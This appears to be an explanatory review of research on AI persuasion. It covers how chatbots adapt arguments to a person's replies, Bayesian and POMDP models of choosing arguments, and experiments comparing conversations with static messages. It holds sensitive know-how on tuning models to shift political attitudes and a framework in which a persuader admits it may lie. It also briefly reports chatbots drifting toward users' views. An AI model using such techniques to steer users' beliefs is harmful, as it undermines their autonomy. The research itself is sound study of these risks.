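# How AI persuaders use a person's replies: adaptation within a conversation compared with training

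## What a conversation gives a persuader that a single message does not

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can argue for a position in a single text or in a conversation, where it can use the person's replies to write its next message. Suppose a campaign has set up a chatbot to argue for a congestion charge, and a nurse starts chatting with it. The chatbot opens with air quality. She answers that she has nothing against clean air, but she drives home from night shifts at five in the morning, when no bus runs. The chatbot then drops air quality and explains that the charge would apply only between seven in the morning and six in the evening. A leaflet would have had to guess her objection or bury the answer among a dozen others.

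The chatbot is the persuader, the party trying to change a belief, and the nurse is the persuadee, the person whose belief is at stake. The leaflet is a static message, which she reads once and which does not respond to her. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) defines a turn as one message from the persuadee plus the persuader's reply. The persuasive conversations in its first experiment had a median length of six turns and 14 minutes. Online feedback is whatever the persuadee's replies reveal during the chat, such as the nurse's remark about night shifts. It does not include a database entry giving her occupation, since the campaign could have bought that beforehand and printed a leaflet for nurses. Tailoring means fitting a message to either kind of fact.

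### Adapting without learning

The chatbot changed its argument, but the model underneath did not change. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training sets, and in an ordinary chat these stay fixed from the first message to the last. At every turn the software feeds the model the whole transcript so far, together with the operator's instructions, and the model generates its next message from that text. If θ stands for the weights, *m* for the persuader's messages and *r* for the persuadee's replies, the model draws message number *t* from the distribution

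p_θ( m_t | instructions, m_1, r_1, … , m_(t−1), r_(t−1) ).

Between turns θ stays the same and the text to the right of the bar grows. That is in-context adaptation: what the model writes changes because the text in front of it has changed. Open a fresh chat without the transcript and nothing about night shifts remains. (Products with a memory feature save notes and paste them into later prompts, which is still a change to the text and not to the weights.)

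Training changes the model's weights, θ, or adds a second model that selects among possible replies, using data on which earlier messages persuaded people. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) did both in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They fine-tuned models on 9,270 highly persuasive conversations and trained a reward model to predict how persuasive a candidate reply would be. In a separate condition, they left the weights alone and added the participant's initial rating and written reasons to the prompt. A model trained to persuade still reads the transcript, so it can also adapt during a conversation. Training draws on thousands of earlier people whose final attitudes researchers recorded, while adaptation uses information from one person whose final attitude nobody has measured yet.

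A chatbot can adapt to a person's replies in ways that don't help it persuade them, for example by conceding point after point. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025), 266 people either debated a controversial topic with an opinionated chatbot or read a static statement. The participants' opinions barely shifted, while the chatbots' stated positions moved a good deal further, toward those of the people they were debating.

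### What a reply reveals

Experimenters measure whether a conversation worked by asking the persuadee to rate her agreement before and after it. The second rating comes after the chat ends, so the persuader can't use it to choose messages. Some experiments include the first rating in the model's prompt, but after that the model can judge her agreement only from what she types. Human persuaders have the same limitation. In the first experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, the debaters and lay persuaders received no feedback on how persuasive they had been. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) represents belief as a hidden state that changes from turn to turn, and the reply as a verbal expression of that state.

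What a person says can mislead a persuader because people are polite. *A Thousand Faces* (2026), a benchmark that tests persuaders on programs that simulate human targets, sorts the target's position into seven categories. Only one counts as success, an explicit statement that the person now accepts the core claim with no condition outstanding. "I understand what you mean", a bare "yes" and agreement on a single detail do not qualify. According to the scoring rules, someone may also politely approve a compromise while still holding the opposite position, which a persuader could easily mistake for success.

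A persuader learns even less from evasive or merely polite replies. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to estimate the chance of persuasion at each point in a dialogue. The estimate fell sharply where a person flatly refused, for instance by saying they choose their own charities. Greetings and pleasantries gave the probes little information.

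The persuadee may also not know what moved her. In *Asking About Attitude Change*, Graham and Coppock (2021) studied survey questions about how a piece of information changed people's attitudes. Respondents often appear to report the level of their attitude rather than the change in it, so a long-standing supporter of a policy says the news made her more supportive. Having people state their level of support first substantially reduced this exaggeration. A persuadee who types "good point, I'm more in favour now" may be making the same substitution, without anyone in the chat to correct it.

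These problems affect some uses of feedback more than others. The nurse's reply made clear which objection the chatbot should answer, but it is harder to tell from the text whether the answer then satisfied her. Replies are probably better evidence about what to say next than about whether the last message worked. A model would need training on many conversations with measured outcomes to learn to judge from replies whether a message worked.

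### Five differences at once

Suppose the nurse ends up more favourable to the charge than a colleague who read the leaflet. It would be natural to credit the well-aimed answer about charging hours. But her conversation differed from the leaflet in at least five respects:

- The persuader could tailor its case to her opening statement, the view she gave before hearing any argument.
- It could respond to her later replies.
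- It delivered more words and more factual claims.
- She spent more time on the subject and paid it more attention.
- She had to put her own thoughts into words, an effort that may shift an opinion whatever comes back.

Only responding to a person's later replies depends on feedback during the argument. A campaign could tailor its message to people's opening statements without a conversation, by collecting the statements in a questionnaire and posting each person a personal letter.

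A conversation and a single message differ in several ways even when researchers try to keep the conditions alike. Havin and Kleinman (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, gave a static bot and a chat bot similar prompts and had both address five policy questions in Hebrew. Participants in the static condition read one paragraph per question. Those in the chat condition talked with a bot on Telegram. A second step shortened each of the bot's messages and copied the participant's style, and a script sent a reminder after five minutes of silence. Participants changed about the same number of answers in each condition. If the chat had changed more answers, the study could not have shown which of these features caused the difference. The tie is no easier to interpret, because a gain from adaptation could have cancelled a loss from something else.

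Pulling the components apart takes comparison conditions that remove some and keep the rest. The main candidates look like this:

| Condition | Uses opening statement | Uses later replies | Words, claims and time | Persuadee writes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short generic message | No | No | Less than in the chat | No |
| Matched static text | If the design allows it | No | Same as in the chat | No |
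| Yoked control | Someone else's | Someone else's | Same as in the chat | If the design asks for it |
| Chat with a model blind to replies | Yes | No | Same as in the chat | Yes |
| Ordinary chat | Yes | Yes | Full | Yes |

Researchers can use matched static texts to test the effect of the quantity of material. Comparing a short message with one as long and as dense in claims as a whole chat shows what volume adds. Releasing the long text in instalments, so that reading takes as long as chatting would, shows what time adds. To isolate the effect of tailoring to a person's opening statement, researchers can compare two static texts of equal length and let the writer see the statement for only one of them. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues included generic and personalized versions of their static messages. A static control can also closely match the setting of a chat. In *Deflecting the Value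 Compass* (2026), a study of how chatbots affect people's values, control participants read a fixed AI-written response in the same chat interface, under the same assistant label, with the reply box removed. This holds the interface and source constant, but everyone facing a given dilemma got the same passage, so tailoring and the amount of text can still differ between the chat and the control.

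Researchers can also test the effect of volume by reducing how much the AI writes. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues limited an AI persuader to messages of about 50 words and delayed each one by about 90 seconds. The number of fact-checkable claims per conversation (claim density) fell from around 37 to around 12. The number of turns barely changed (6.4 against 6.5), so the model had about as many chances to respond to the person, but less room in each reply.

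A yoked control gives each participant the messages that the model wrote for someone else, so both groups read the same text but only one gets responses to their own replies. *When Are Tutorial Dialogues More Effective Than Reading?* (VanLehn, Graesser and colleagues, 2007) describes a version used in education research, in which one other learner watched each recorded session between a learner and a computer tutor. Published reports differ on whether the tutored learners gained more. In a persuasion study, the messages may not fit the second reader. The nurse's colleague, for example, would read an answer about night shifts that he does not work. Such a mismatched conversation may persuade less than a good general leaflet, in which case the comparison overstates the effect of adaptation. Pairing people who gave similar opening statements would reduce the mismatch.

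In principle, the cleanest test of online feedback is a chat in which the model never sees the person's later replies. The persuadee gives an opening statement, the model argues, and she writes back, but the software withholds her reply, so the model continues from her opening statement and its own earlier messages. She reads and writes as much as in an ordinary chat, so any difference in final attitude should come from the response to her later replies. But she will notice that the model is ignoring them. If she asks about the hours and gets another paragraph on asthma, her irritation counts against the model, and the measured difference combines the benefit of answering her with the harm of seeming not to listen.

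The persuadee's own effort is the easiest part of a conversation to overlook, and the most instructive evidence on it comes from research on tutoring. Reviewing earlier experiments, VanLehn and colleagues found that interactive tutoring usually beat a control in which students only read a text or watched a lecture. When the control students also answered questions or solved problems, the advantage usually disappeared. In the team's own seven experiments, which held content constant, dialogue was reliably better only when beginners studied material written for more advanced students. Learning physics differs from changing one's mind about a political issue, but these results are reason to distrust any comparison between people who chat and people who only read. An easy remedy is to have the readers type responses too, even if nothing answers them.

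### How studies measure persuasion

All these comparisons need a common yardstick. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had each participant rate a policy on three scales from 0 to 100. For a British target of net zero emissions by 2050, the questions were whether the participant supported it, whether it was a bad idea (scored in reverse) and whether it would have good consequences. Participants answered the same questions again after the conversation. A control group chatted about non-political topics such as dogs or office work. The persuasive effect is then

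mean final rating of the treated group − mean final rating of the control group,

in percentage points. If people who argued with the chatbot finish at 62 on average and the control group at 54, the effect is 8 points. Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the outset, and adjusting for the initial ratings makes the estimate more precise.

A control group shows how much ratings move when nobody argues. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of persuasion by voice, the control group's ratings before and after correlated at .94, so opinions were highly stable without persuasion. Without a control, change is hard to interpret. *DeliberationBench* (2026) reports that 44 percent of participants said talking to a model had changed their views on US political questions, and that their ratings differed by an average of 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 10. That average ignores direction, so a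 random shift counts as much as a persuaded one of the same size.

*Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments* found that measured effects are larger when people give ratings both before and after a message than when they give them only afterwards. One possible explanation is that being asked again prompts people to revise their answer. Participants may also say what they think the researchers want to hear. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain this way. When they contacted people again after five to ten months, 1.9 points of an original 12.9 remained, so their argument applies more strongly to those 1.9 points than to the 11 that faded.

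A study's results also depend on which outcome it measures. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) distinguishes a belief switch, in which someone reverses their stance, from a belief shift, which is how far and in which direction they moved. A fall in support from 80 to 60 is a large shift but not a switch, so studies that count changed yes-or-no answers, as Havin and Kleinman did, can miss it.

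Papers also report gains in two forms that are easy to confuse. An absolute gain is the difference in percentage points, and a relative gain divides that difference by the effect of the weaker condition. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues compared a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to a 200-word static message, the message moved people 6.9 points and the conversation moved them 3.60 points further, a relative gain of 52 percent. The same absolute gain is larger in relative terms when the message is weaker. A gain of 3.60 points would be 120 percent over a message that moved people 3 points, but 24 percent over one that moved them 15.

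## When adapting to replies should help, in theory

Reading someone's replies helps a persuader only if it leads to a better choice of what to say next. *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion* (Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg, 2021) gives the example of a health adviser who wants a student to join a programme for quitting smoking. The student is reluctant but does not explain why. The student may expect to become anxious, eat less and lose too much weight, or to eat more while studying and gain too much. Reassurance about one worry wouldn't help a student with the other, so the adviser has to work out from the conversation which worry the student has.

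### A decision with a hidden state

The student's worry is a hidden state: it affects how well each argument will work, but the adviser cannot observe it. The adviser can, however, give each possible worry a probability and revise the probabilities after every reply. Bayes' rule gives the revision. If b(s) is the probability of objection *s* before the reply, *a* the argument the persuader has just made and *r* the reply, the new probability is

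b′(s) = P(r | s, a) b(s) / Σ P(r | s′, a) b(s′),

where the sum runs over all the possible objections s′. An objection becomes more probable when the people who hold it are more likely than others to reply in that way.

The standard mathematical description of such a problem is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It consists of possible states (the objections), actions (the arguments), observations (the replies) and rewards (the movement in belief), together with the probabilities that connect them. "Partially observable" means that the persuader sees the replies but not the objection behind them. "Markov" means that the current state and the next action are enough to predict what follows, so all the persuader needs to keep from the earlier conversation is how probable each objection now is. Solving a POMDP yields a policy, a rule that picks the best next action for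 any set of these probabilities. The best action can be a question that changes nobody's mind, if the answer will show which argument to use.

Exact solutions are rarely practical. Hadoux and colleagues note that researchers had already applied POMDPs to argument, and that the number of states grows very quickly once the model has to represent what an opponent thinks. If someone may accept or reject each of 20 arguments, the model has to track more than a million combinations.

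A chatbot built on a language model does not explicitly do this arithmetic. *MA²P* (2026), a framework for persuasive agents, gives a model the dialogue so far and a general strategy, then asks it to think from the persuadee's perspective and write five concrete strategies. The POMDP is still useful for calculating how much a reply could help a persuader that used it well.

### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, a chatbot is arguing for a congestion charge with a driver who has one of four objections. The probability is 0.4 that she thinks she can't afford the charge, 0.3 that she has no alternative to driving, 0.2 that she doubts traffic would fall, and 0.1 that she doesn't trust the council with the money. An answer to her actual objection raises her support by 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and any other answer has no effect.

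| Approach | Average gain in points |
| --- | --- |
| One answer, to the commonest objection | 0.4 × 10 = 4 |
| Two answers, both chosen in advance | (0.4 + 0.3) × 10 = 7 |
| Two answers, the second chosen after her reply | 4 + 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 = 8.8 |
| One long message that answers all four at full strength | 10 |

Suppose the chatbot starts with affordability and the argument fails. That rules out the first objection and raises the probabilities of the others to 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17. This alone doesn't help, because the chatbot would have turned to the lack of alternatives anyway. What she writes may be more useful. Suppose she mentions that she finishes work at five in the morning, and that 80 percent of people with no alternative to driving would write something like this, compared with 10 percent of people with either of the other remaining objections. By Bayes' rule, the probability that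 she has no alternative rises from 0.5 to 0.89. A different reply might have pointed to distrust of the council, which a chatbot following the script would never have reached.

If the chatbot's best guess after reading the reply is right 80 percent of the time, the second answer adds 4.8 points on average, for a total of 8.8. Two answers chosen in advance would have gained 7, so adaptation adds 1.8. In general, if the guess is right with probability *q*, adaptation adds 6*q* − 3 points. That is 3 points if the guess is always right and nothing if it is right half the time, because the chatbot would do equally well by ignoring her reply and answering the next most common objection. A chatbot that took misleading replies at face value and was right only 40 percent of the time would total 6.4 points, less than the 7 from answers chosen in advance.

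The gain from adapting also depends on how predictable people's objections are. If all four objections were equally common, two answers chosen in advance would gain only 5 points, while a pair adapted to the person's reply with an accuracy of 0.8 would gain 8.5. When nearly everyone has the same objection, adapting adds little because a leaflet can answer it.

The gain is largest in the last row of the table, where the persuader does not adapt at all. Volume can substitute for adaptation, because a persuader that answers every objection does not need to know which one the person holds. This matters for language models, which can produce dozens of factual claims in a few minutes.

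The long message can replace the adaptive chat only if its length doesn't weaken it. If the reader skims, so that each answer keeps less than 88 percent of its effect, the adaptive chat persuades her more. Answers to objections she doesn't hold might also bore her or make her suspicious. If each of these takes away a point, the long message, which contains three, gains 7 points. The adaptive chat gains about 8.1, provided it stops as soon as an answer works, which it would have to recognise from her reply.

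Information from before the conversation can also substitute for adaptation. If a questionnaire had identified her objection with the same 0.8 accuracy, a letter with a single argument would gain 8 points. Her later replies could then add at most 2 more points.

### Theories that favour conversation

In this model, a conversation's only advantage is a better choice of argument. Psychologists have proposed others. In *Scaling up interactive argumentation by providing counterarguments with a chatbot*, Altay, Schwartz and colleagues start from the view that discussion convinces people better than one-way messages do. The reasoning is close to the hidden-objection model. Someone who thinks of a counterargument while reading a leaflet gets no reply and may go on believing that it has no answer. In a discussion, she can raise it, and the other side has to address it.

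The team built a chatbot that offered rebuttals to the most common arguments against genetically modified organisms. Attitudes became much more positive both when participants picked the rebuttals relevant to them in the chatbot and when they saw all of them at once. This is what the worked example predicts when one text can cover the main objections. Participants who used the chatbot also chose the rebuttals themselves, so it did not have to infer anything from what they said.

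The elaboration likelihood model, an influential theory, describes two routes to persuasion, which differ in how much effort people put into thinking about an argument (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*). On the central route, people work through the argument's substance and come up with questions and objections, while on the peripheral route they pay little attention and rely on cues and shortcuts. The theory holds that the central route produces larger and longer-lasting persuasion. Since a conversation obliges people to respond, it should push them towards that route.

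Argyle and colleagues therefore predicted that a generic single message would persuade least, followed by a single message targeted at the person's background and views, then a conversation in which the model argued directly. They expected a motivational interview, a technique that draws out people's own reasons for changing, to persuade most. Their two experiments did not produce this order, and the interview, in which the model offered no new arguments, was often the weakest of the four.

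Elaboration and adaptation would both make a conversation more persuasive than a leaflet, but only adaptation requires the chatbot to see the person's replies. If the advantage comes from the person's effort, a chatbot that cannot see the replies should persuade about as well as an ordinary one, apart from any irritation at being ignored. It should do worse if the advantage comes from answering the right objection.

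### Why the advantage might not appear

Effort can also work against the persuader. According to theories of motivated reasoning, people argue back against information that contradicts a strong belief because they want to keep the belief. Argyle and colleagues point out that close engagement can amplify this response, which can shrink, cancel or even reverse the effect of the information. A sceptic reading a leaflet has a few minutes of material to argue against in her head, while a chatbot also asks what she thinks and lets her type her objections.

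Arguing back may leave her more confident than before. In an experiment reported in *Resistance strategies and attitude certainty in persuasion*, people who thought they had countered strong arguments were more certain of their attitudes afterwards (6.93 on average) than people who thought they had countered weak ones (6.38). The two groups' attitudes did not reliably differ. By this logic, a chatbot that makes a good case but fails to convince someone could make that person harder to convince next time. The worked example does not account for this.

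A persuader may also misread a reply, because the objection someone types may not be the one that matters to her. A driver who is short of money, for example, may find it easier to complain about the buses. Even an excellent answer about buses then wastes a turn. Predicting what people will say next is also hard. Rosenfeld and Kraus, in *Providing Arguments in Discussions Based on the Prediction of Human Argumentative Behavior*, analysed more than 130 discussions and 140 questionnaires and found that formal argumentation theory was a poor guide to the arguments people chose. Their own model reached 76 percent accuracy. That is close to the 0.8 in the worked example, but predicting someone's next argument is easier than identifying the objection that keeps her from agreeing.

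### Programs that chose arguments before large language models

Rosenfeld and Kraus later built a persuasive program called SPA, which combined a formal model of argument with machine learning and Markovian optimisation, the family of methods that includes the POMDP. In two field experiments with more than 100 people, SPA changed people's minds significantly more often than a simpler program and did at least as well as human persuaders. The two programs differed in several ways, so the result does not show how much using people's replies helped SPA.

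The computer scientist Anthony Hunter's group at University College London ran experiments that better isolate the choice of argument. In *Impact of Argument Type and Concerns in Argumentation with a Chatbot*, Chalaguine, Hamilton and colleagues (2019) used a chatbot to try to persuade meat eaters to eat less meat. The chatbot first asked whether they cared more about their health or about the environment and animals, then presented 12 arguments. The strategic version used only arguments about the concern the person had picked, while the baseline version used six about each. Everyone saw the same number of arguments, so that number could not explain any difference between the versions' effects.

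Before and after the chat, participants said whether they would consider eating less meat, on a five-step scale from "definitely wouldn't" to "definitely would". Among the 50 people who talked to the strategic chatbot, the changes added up to 32 steps towards "definitely would", compared with 10 among the 50 who talked to the baseline chatbot. A second pair of chatbots kept asking people why they ate meat if they agreed with an argument. Their totals were 22 steps for the strategic version and 5 for the baseline. The question annoyed many participants, which may be why both of these chatbots did worse than their counterparts in the first pair.

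Ten of the 100 people who talked to a baseline chatbot became less willing to cut down, and none of the 100 who talked to a strategic one did. This fits the idea that irrelevant arguments can make people less willing to change. Both chatbots also asked people whether they agreed with each argument, and the answers barely differed between the two versions. In the first pair, participants rejected about 3.5 of the 12 arguments in either condition. People evidently agreed with many arguments that did not change their willingness, so a persuader that treated agreement as a sign of progress would have misjudged how well it was doing.

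Strictly speaking, the chatbot did not adapt to replies. It could not understand language, and the only information it used was the answer to a question it asked before the argument began.

Chalaguine and Hunter (2020), in *A Persuasive Chatbot using a Crowd-Sourced Argument Graph and Concerns*, came closer to online feedback. Their chatbot defended university tuition fees in the UK against objections that people typed in their own words. It used an argument graph, a network in which each arrow links an argument to one that it attacks. The graph was built from 1,288 arguments that the researchers had collected from the public. For each objection, the chatbot found the most similar argument in the graph and replied with one of its counterarguments. The baseline version picked one at random. The strategic version classified the concern behind the objection, for example student debt or fairness,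 and chose a counterargument about the same concern. If it found no match, it used one of seven stock arguments.

Of the 50 people who talked to the strategic version, 23 moved towards its position and one moved away. With the baseline version, four moved towards it and five away. The average chat contained about 12 arguments, seven of them stock ones, so the choice of roughly five arguments would have to account for nearly all of such a large difference. With 50 people in each group, the true effect could well be smaller. The strategic version did not make people feel better understood (15 said yes, against 16 for the baseline), although more of them called its arguments relevant (31 against 21). A later chatbot by the same two researchers, described in the survey *Computational Argumentation-based Chatbots* (2024), worked with a much smaller graph organised by concern, which suggests that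 such a program does not need a large store of arguments.

Hadoux and colleagues built the most elaborate of these systems, but its results were the weakest. Their program debated whether to abolish the £9,000 tuition fee, always arguing against the participant's view. It estimated what people believed from the public's ratings of 146 arguments, and predicted their concerns from a short personality test and background questions. Participants chose their replies from a menu. Before each move, the program simulated 1,000 ways the dialogue might continue and picked the argument with the best expected result, a method called Monte Carlo tree search. The baseline program picked at random among the counterarguments to whatever the participant had just chosen.

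On a scale from −3 to 3, beliefs changed by an average of 0.162 among the 126 people who talked to the strategic program and 0.139 among the 119 who talked to the baseline. That gap, about 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 100, gives little reason to think that the programs differed. Hadoux and colleagues conclude that the strategic program was the better persuader, and only its change was statistically significant, but testing each change against zero does not compare the two programs. Under formal argumentation theory, a program wins a dialogue when it has an answer to everything the participant says. In those dialogues, participants mostly kept their opinions, and the random baseline did slightly better than the strategic program (0.203 against 0.165).

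The two studies of tuition fees suggest that reading a concern from someone's own words may work better than predicting it from a personality test and planning ahead. But the studies also differed in their scales, their arguments and the side the program took, any of which could help explain the difference in results. In both, the baseline program also responded to what people said, so the studies measure what a persuader gains by choosing well among relevant answers. That is probably less than it gains by giving relevant answers at all.

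### Bayesian persuasion

Economists use the term Bayesian persuasion for a different problem, in which the person being persuaded updates their beliefs. The persuader knows something the other side doesn't, and decides in advance what to disclose in which circumstances. In the usual example, an adviser writes references for students, a third of whom are excellent and the rest weak. A company gains 1 from hiring an excellent student, loses 1 from hiring a weak one, and gets 0 if it hires nobody. The company hires no one if the adviser praises everyone, because the letters then carry no information, and hires the excellent third if the adviser is honest.

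The adviser can do better by praising all the excellent students and just under half of the weak ones. Out of 300 students, 100 excellent ones and just under 100 weak ones then get good references. Slightly more than half of the students with good references are excellent, so the company does best to hire them all. Nearly two thirds of the students get a job, and the company has followed Bayes' rule throughout.

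The adviser knows the company's prior beliefs and payoffs from the start, so needs no feedback. Replies would help only if the adviser were unsure of these, such as how much a bad hire would cost the company. Basic Bayesian persuasion is therefore a theory of how to design a single message.

Applying it to ordinary conversation raises a problem of trust, since the company has to believe that the adviser really follows the rule. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, have the persuader describe its own honesty as part of the message. A car seller might admit that if the car were bad, there would be an 80 percent chance of a lie. If *p* is the probability that the offer is good, *g* what the persuadee gains from a good one and *l* what she loses from a bad one, she should still accept as long as the chance of a lie about a bad offer is no more than

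p g / ((1 − p) l).

In one of the paper's scenarios, a farmer is considering a new method that has an 80 percent chance of working. He would gain 1 unit if it worked and lose 5 if it failed, so without further information he should refuse. By the formula, he can rationally follow a recommendation from someone who would hide that the method would fail up to 80 percent of the time.

He and colleagues tested the idea mostly on language models playing the persuadee. When DeepSeek-V3.1 was the persuader and was given only the scenario, the version in everyday language won acceptance in 96 percent of cases on average, compared with 84 percent for a simple prompt and 86 percent for one using classical rhetoric. These averages include small models that tended to accept almost anything.

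The framework covers a single turn. The paper tested longer exchanges between two models, with DeepSeek-V3.1 trying to persuade GPT-5 over three rounds. The everyday-language version kept its high success rate throughout. A persuader that began with explicit calculations and then switched to everyday language did better in the later rounds than one that kept calculating. But the researchers had specified the switch beforehand, so the result supports using a good sequence more than it supports adapting to GPT-5's replies. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) also assigns the roles of "Sender" and "Receiver" to models, and tells the Sender that information is its only means of influence.

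A model told to act as a rational decision-maker easily fits a theory about rational decision-makers. It has no practical constraints, such as night shifts, and no pride to protect, so its replies may reveal more about what would persuade it than a person's would. In one part of the study by He and colleagues, 25 AI researchers compared pairs of messages and preferred the Bayesian ones 63 percent of the time. They judged how persuasive the messages seemed, but the study didn't measure whether their own beliefs changed.

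## Experiments comparing conversations with single messages

The simplest test of whether a conversation persuades better than a single message is to randomly assign people to one or the other and compare their attitudes afterwards. The largest such experiment found a clear advantage for conversation, while four smaller projects found none. Some of the smaller projects could easily have missed an advantage that large. In others, people who read a text got at least as many arguments as people who chatted.

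### A conversation against 200 words

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three studies between December 2024 and May 2025. About 42,000 adults in the UK took part through Prolific, a platform that pays people to answer surveys, many of them more than once. They first had to write a few sentences about what they would change in the world, and people whose answers made no sense could not continue. The sample therefore leaves out people who are unwilling to write. Such people would also tell a chatbot little in real life, so conversation might have a smaller advantage over single messages in a campaign than it had in the studies.

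Participants then rated a policy and explained the rating in their own words. Some then talked with a model, which greeted them and immediately began arguing for the policy. They had to reply at least twice, and could then stop without losing pay or continue for up to ten turns. The conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. Other participants read a single message of about 200 words from the same model.

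In one study, 1,503 people read a static message written by GPT-4o and 6,686 talked to the model. The message moved readers 6.1 points relative to the control group, and a conversation moved people 2.94 points further (95 percent confidence interval 1.45 to 4.43). In another study, 926 people read a static message written by GPT-4.5 and 2,625 talked to the model. That message moved readers 6.9 points, and a conversation moved people 3.60 points further (2.55 to 4.65). The intervals show the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, and both lie above zero, so chance is unlikely to explain the additional effect of conversation in either study.

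With GPT-4o, the static message moved people by 6.1 points, so the gain from conversation was 48 percent, close to the 52 percent for GPT-4.5. The paper gives the GPT-4o gain as 41 percent, which would be right if the static message had moved people by about 7.2 points. The 200-word message was about two thirds as persuasive as a nine-minute conversation.

The design removes some of the usual differences between reading and chatting. All participants, including those who only read, put their opinion into words before the persuasion began. In both formats, the model was given information about the participant about half the time, so tailoring to people's opening statements should not give the conversation an advantage.

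However, people who talked with GPT-4o received nine messages on average and wrote seven or eight, while people who read the static message received one and wrote none. The model's instructions also differed. In most conversations it followed a randomly chosen strategy, such as telling stories or presenting evidence, but for the static message its only instruction was to persuade the reader in about 200 words. The strategies probably explain little of the gap. Conversations in which the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible still moved people 8.34 points on average, even though that average includes small, weak models.

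### A month later

The researchers contacted participants in the GPT-4o study again after a month. The study also included conversations about a much wider range of policies, but these had no static message for comparison.

| Effect of GPT-4o, in points | Right afterwards | One month later | Share remaining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Static message on ten policies | 6.05 | 3.00 | 50% |
| Conversation on the same ten policies | 8.80 | 3.17 | 36% |
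| Conversation on a wider range of policies | 8.99 | 3.75 | 42% |

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues present the 36 and 42 percent as evidence of durable change, and more than three points after a month is a lot for a nine-minute chat. But the message had almost the same effect by then. The conversation's lead had shrunk from nearly 3 points to 0.17, a decline too large to put down to chance comfortably (p = 0.019). The estimates after a month are less precise, so a difference of a point in either direction would still fit the data. (The 2.94 points come from a separate analysis without the control group, which is why they differ slightly from the gap in the table.)

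The lead could have faded for at least two reasons. A short message can cover the main arguments for a policy, and people may forget whatever a conversation adds. Alternatively, some of the immediate gain may have come from people's politeness towards a partner they had just spent nine minutes with, in which case the conversation changed beliefs less than the first ratings suggested. Either way, a short message would have done about as well for a campaign whose vote is a month away.

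### Six turns about immigration and schools

Argyle and colleagues ran two experiments in May 2024 with GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. One was about immigration and had 1,862 American participants. The other was about how far teachers should bring their social and political views into the classroom and had 1,819. GPT-4 argued against the position each participant had taken at the start.

Each experiment had six groups of roughly 310 people. Four groups each received one of the approaches described earlier (a generic message, a message fitted to the person, a direct argument or a motivational interview). Each of these conversations had six turns. The two control groups read or chatted about board games.

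Seven of the eight combinations of topic and approach moved attitudes significantly, typically by 2.5 to 4 points. The exception was the motivational interview about immigration. The generic message, the message fitted to the person and the direct-argument conversation had similar effects, so neither fitting the message nor holding a conversation brought a clear gain. The fitted message is the fairer comparison for the conversations because GPT-4 knew people's backgrounds in both.

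The team checked whether the groups had received the same main argument. GPT-4o wrote a one-sentence summary of the main argument each participant received, and the team converted each summary into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that similar arguments had similar numbers. The summaries overlapped strongly across the groups, so people in the conversations received much the same main argument as the readers, although the full texts differed in style. The check doesn't settle whether the conversations contained more information, because a one-sentence summary doesn't show how many supporting facts came with the argument.

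According to the paper, the experiments could reliably detect differences between the approaches as small as about 2 points, or about 1.5 points by a later calculation. The sessions lasted from a few seconds to a few minutes, and Argyle and colleagues caution that longer conversations in other settings might produce different results.

### The same arguments in three formats

In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) tried to move people towards the middle of a seven-point scale measuring agreement with reducing immigration to the United States. All participants started on one side of the midpoint. One group of 277 people read a list of arguments. Another 287 chatted with GPT-4o, which had the same list in its instructions. A further 283 talked with a participant from the opposite side, who could also see the list and earned a dollar if they changed their partner's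 opinion.

People who read the text moved towards the middle the most, followed by those who chatted with the AI and then those who talked to a human, but none of the differences between groups was statistically significant. After adjustment for people's starting points and backgrounds, both kinds of conversation left people about 0.13 steps further from the middle than the text did. This difference was borderline significant, and it makes a sizeable advantage for conversation unlikely.

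The paper's abstract reports that polarization fell by roughly 10 percentage points in all three formats, but the change among people who talked to a human was not statistically significant (p = 0.143). The 10-point figure appears to mean 10 percent of people's initial distance from the middle, which was about 1.9 steps among the human persuaders. A tenth of that is about 0.2 steps, or about 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100, similar to the effects that Argyle and colleagues found.

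All three groups in this experiment received persuasion, so there was no control group. Because nobody started in the middle of the scale, careless answers the second time would also tend to shift towards the middle. The true effects may therefore be smaller than the measured ones. This shift should be similar in all three groups, so it should not bias the comparison between formats.

People who chatted with the AI felt that it had addressed their individual concerns better than readers felt the text had, and they enjoyed the experience more, but they did not change their minds more than the readers did. In Walter's further analysis, people who said they had learned something, or who trusted the source, tended to change their minds more. Enjoyment and feeling that one's concerns had been addressed did not reliably predict how much people changed their minds once he took learning and trust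 into account. He stresses that these are correlations, since people reported all of this after the conversation.

The formats shared a list of arguments but presented different numbers of them. The list contained ten arguments, five for each side. A typical AI chat used four of them, plus one of the model's own, while a typical human conversation used two from the list and three in all. Readers therefore saw more than twice as many of the listed arguments as people in the AI chats, though the chatbot may have partly made up for this by choosing the relevant ones.

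Within the AI chats, however, participants who received more arguments moved less, by about 0.1 steps for each additional argument. Walter interprets this as a sign that the extra arguments added little new information and put people off. An equally possible explanation is that stubborn participants kept objecting and so drew more arguments out of the chatbot.

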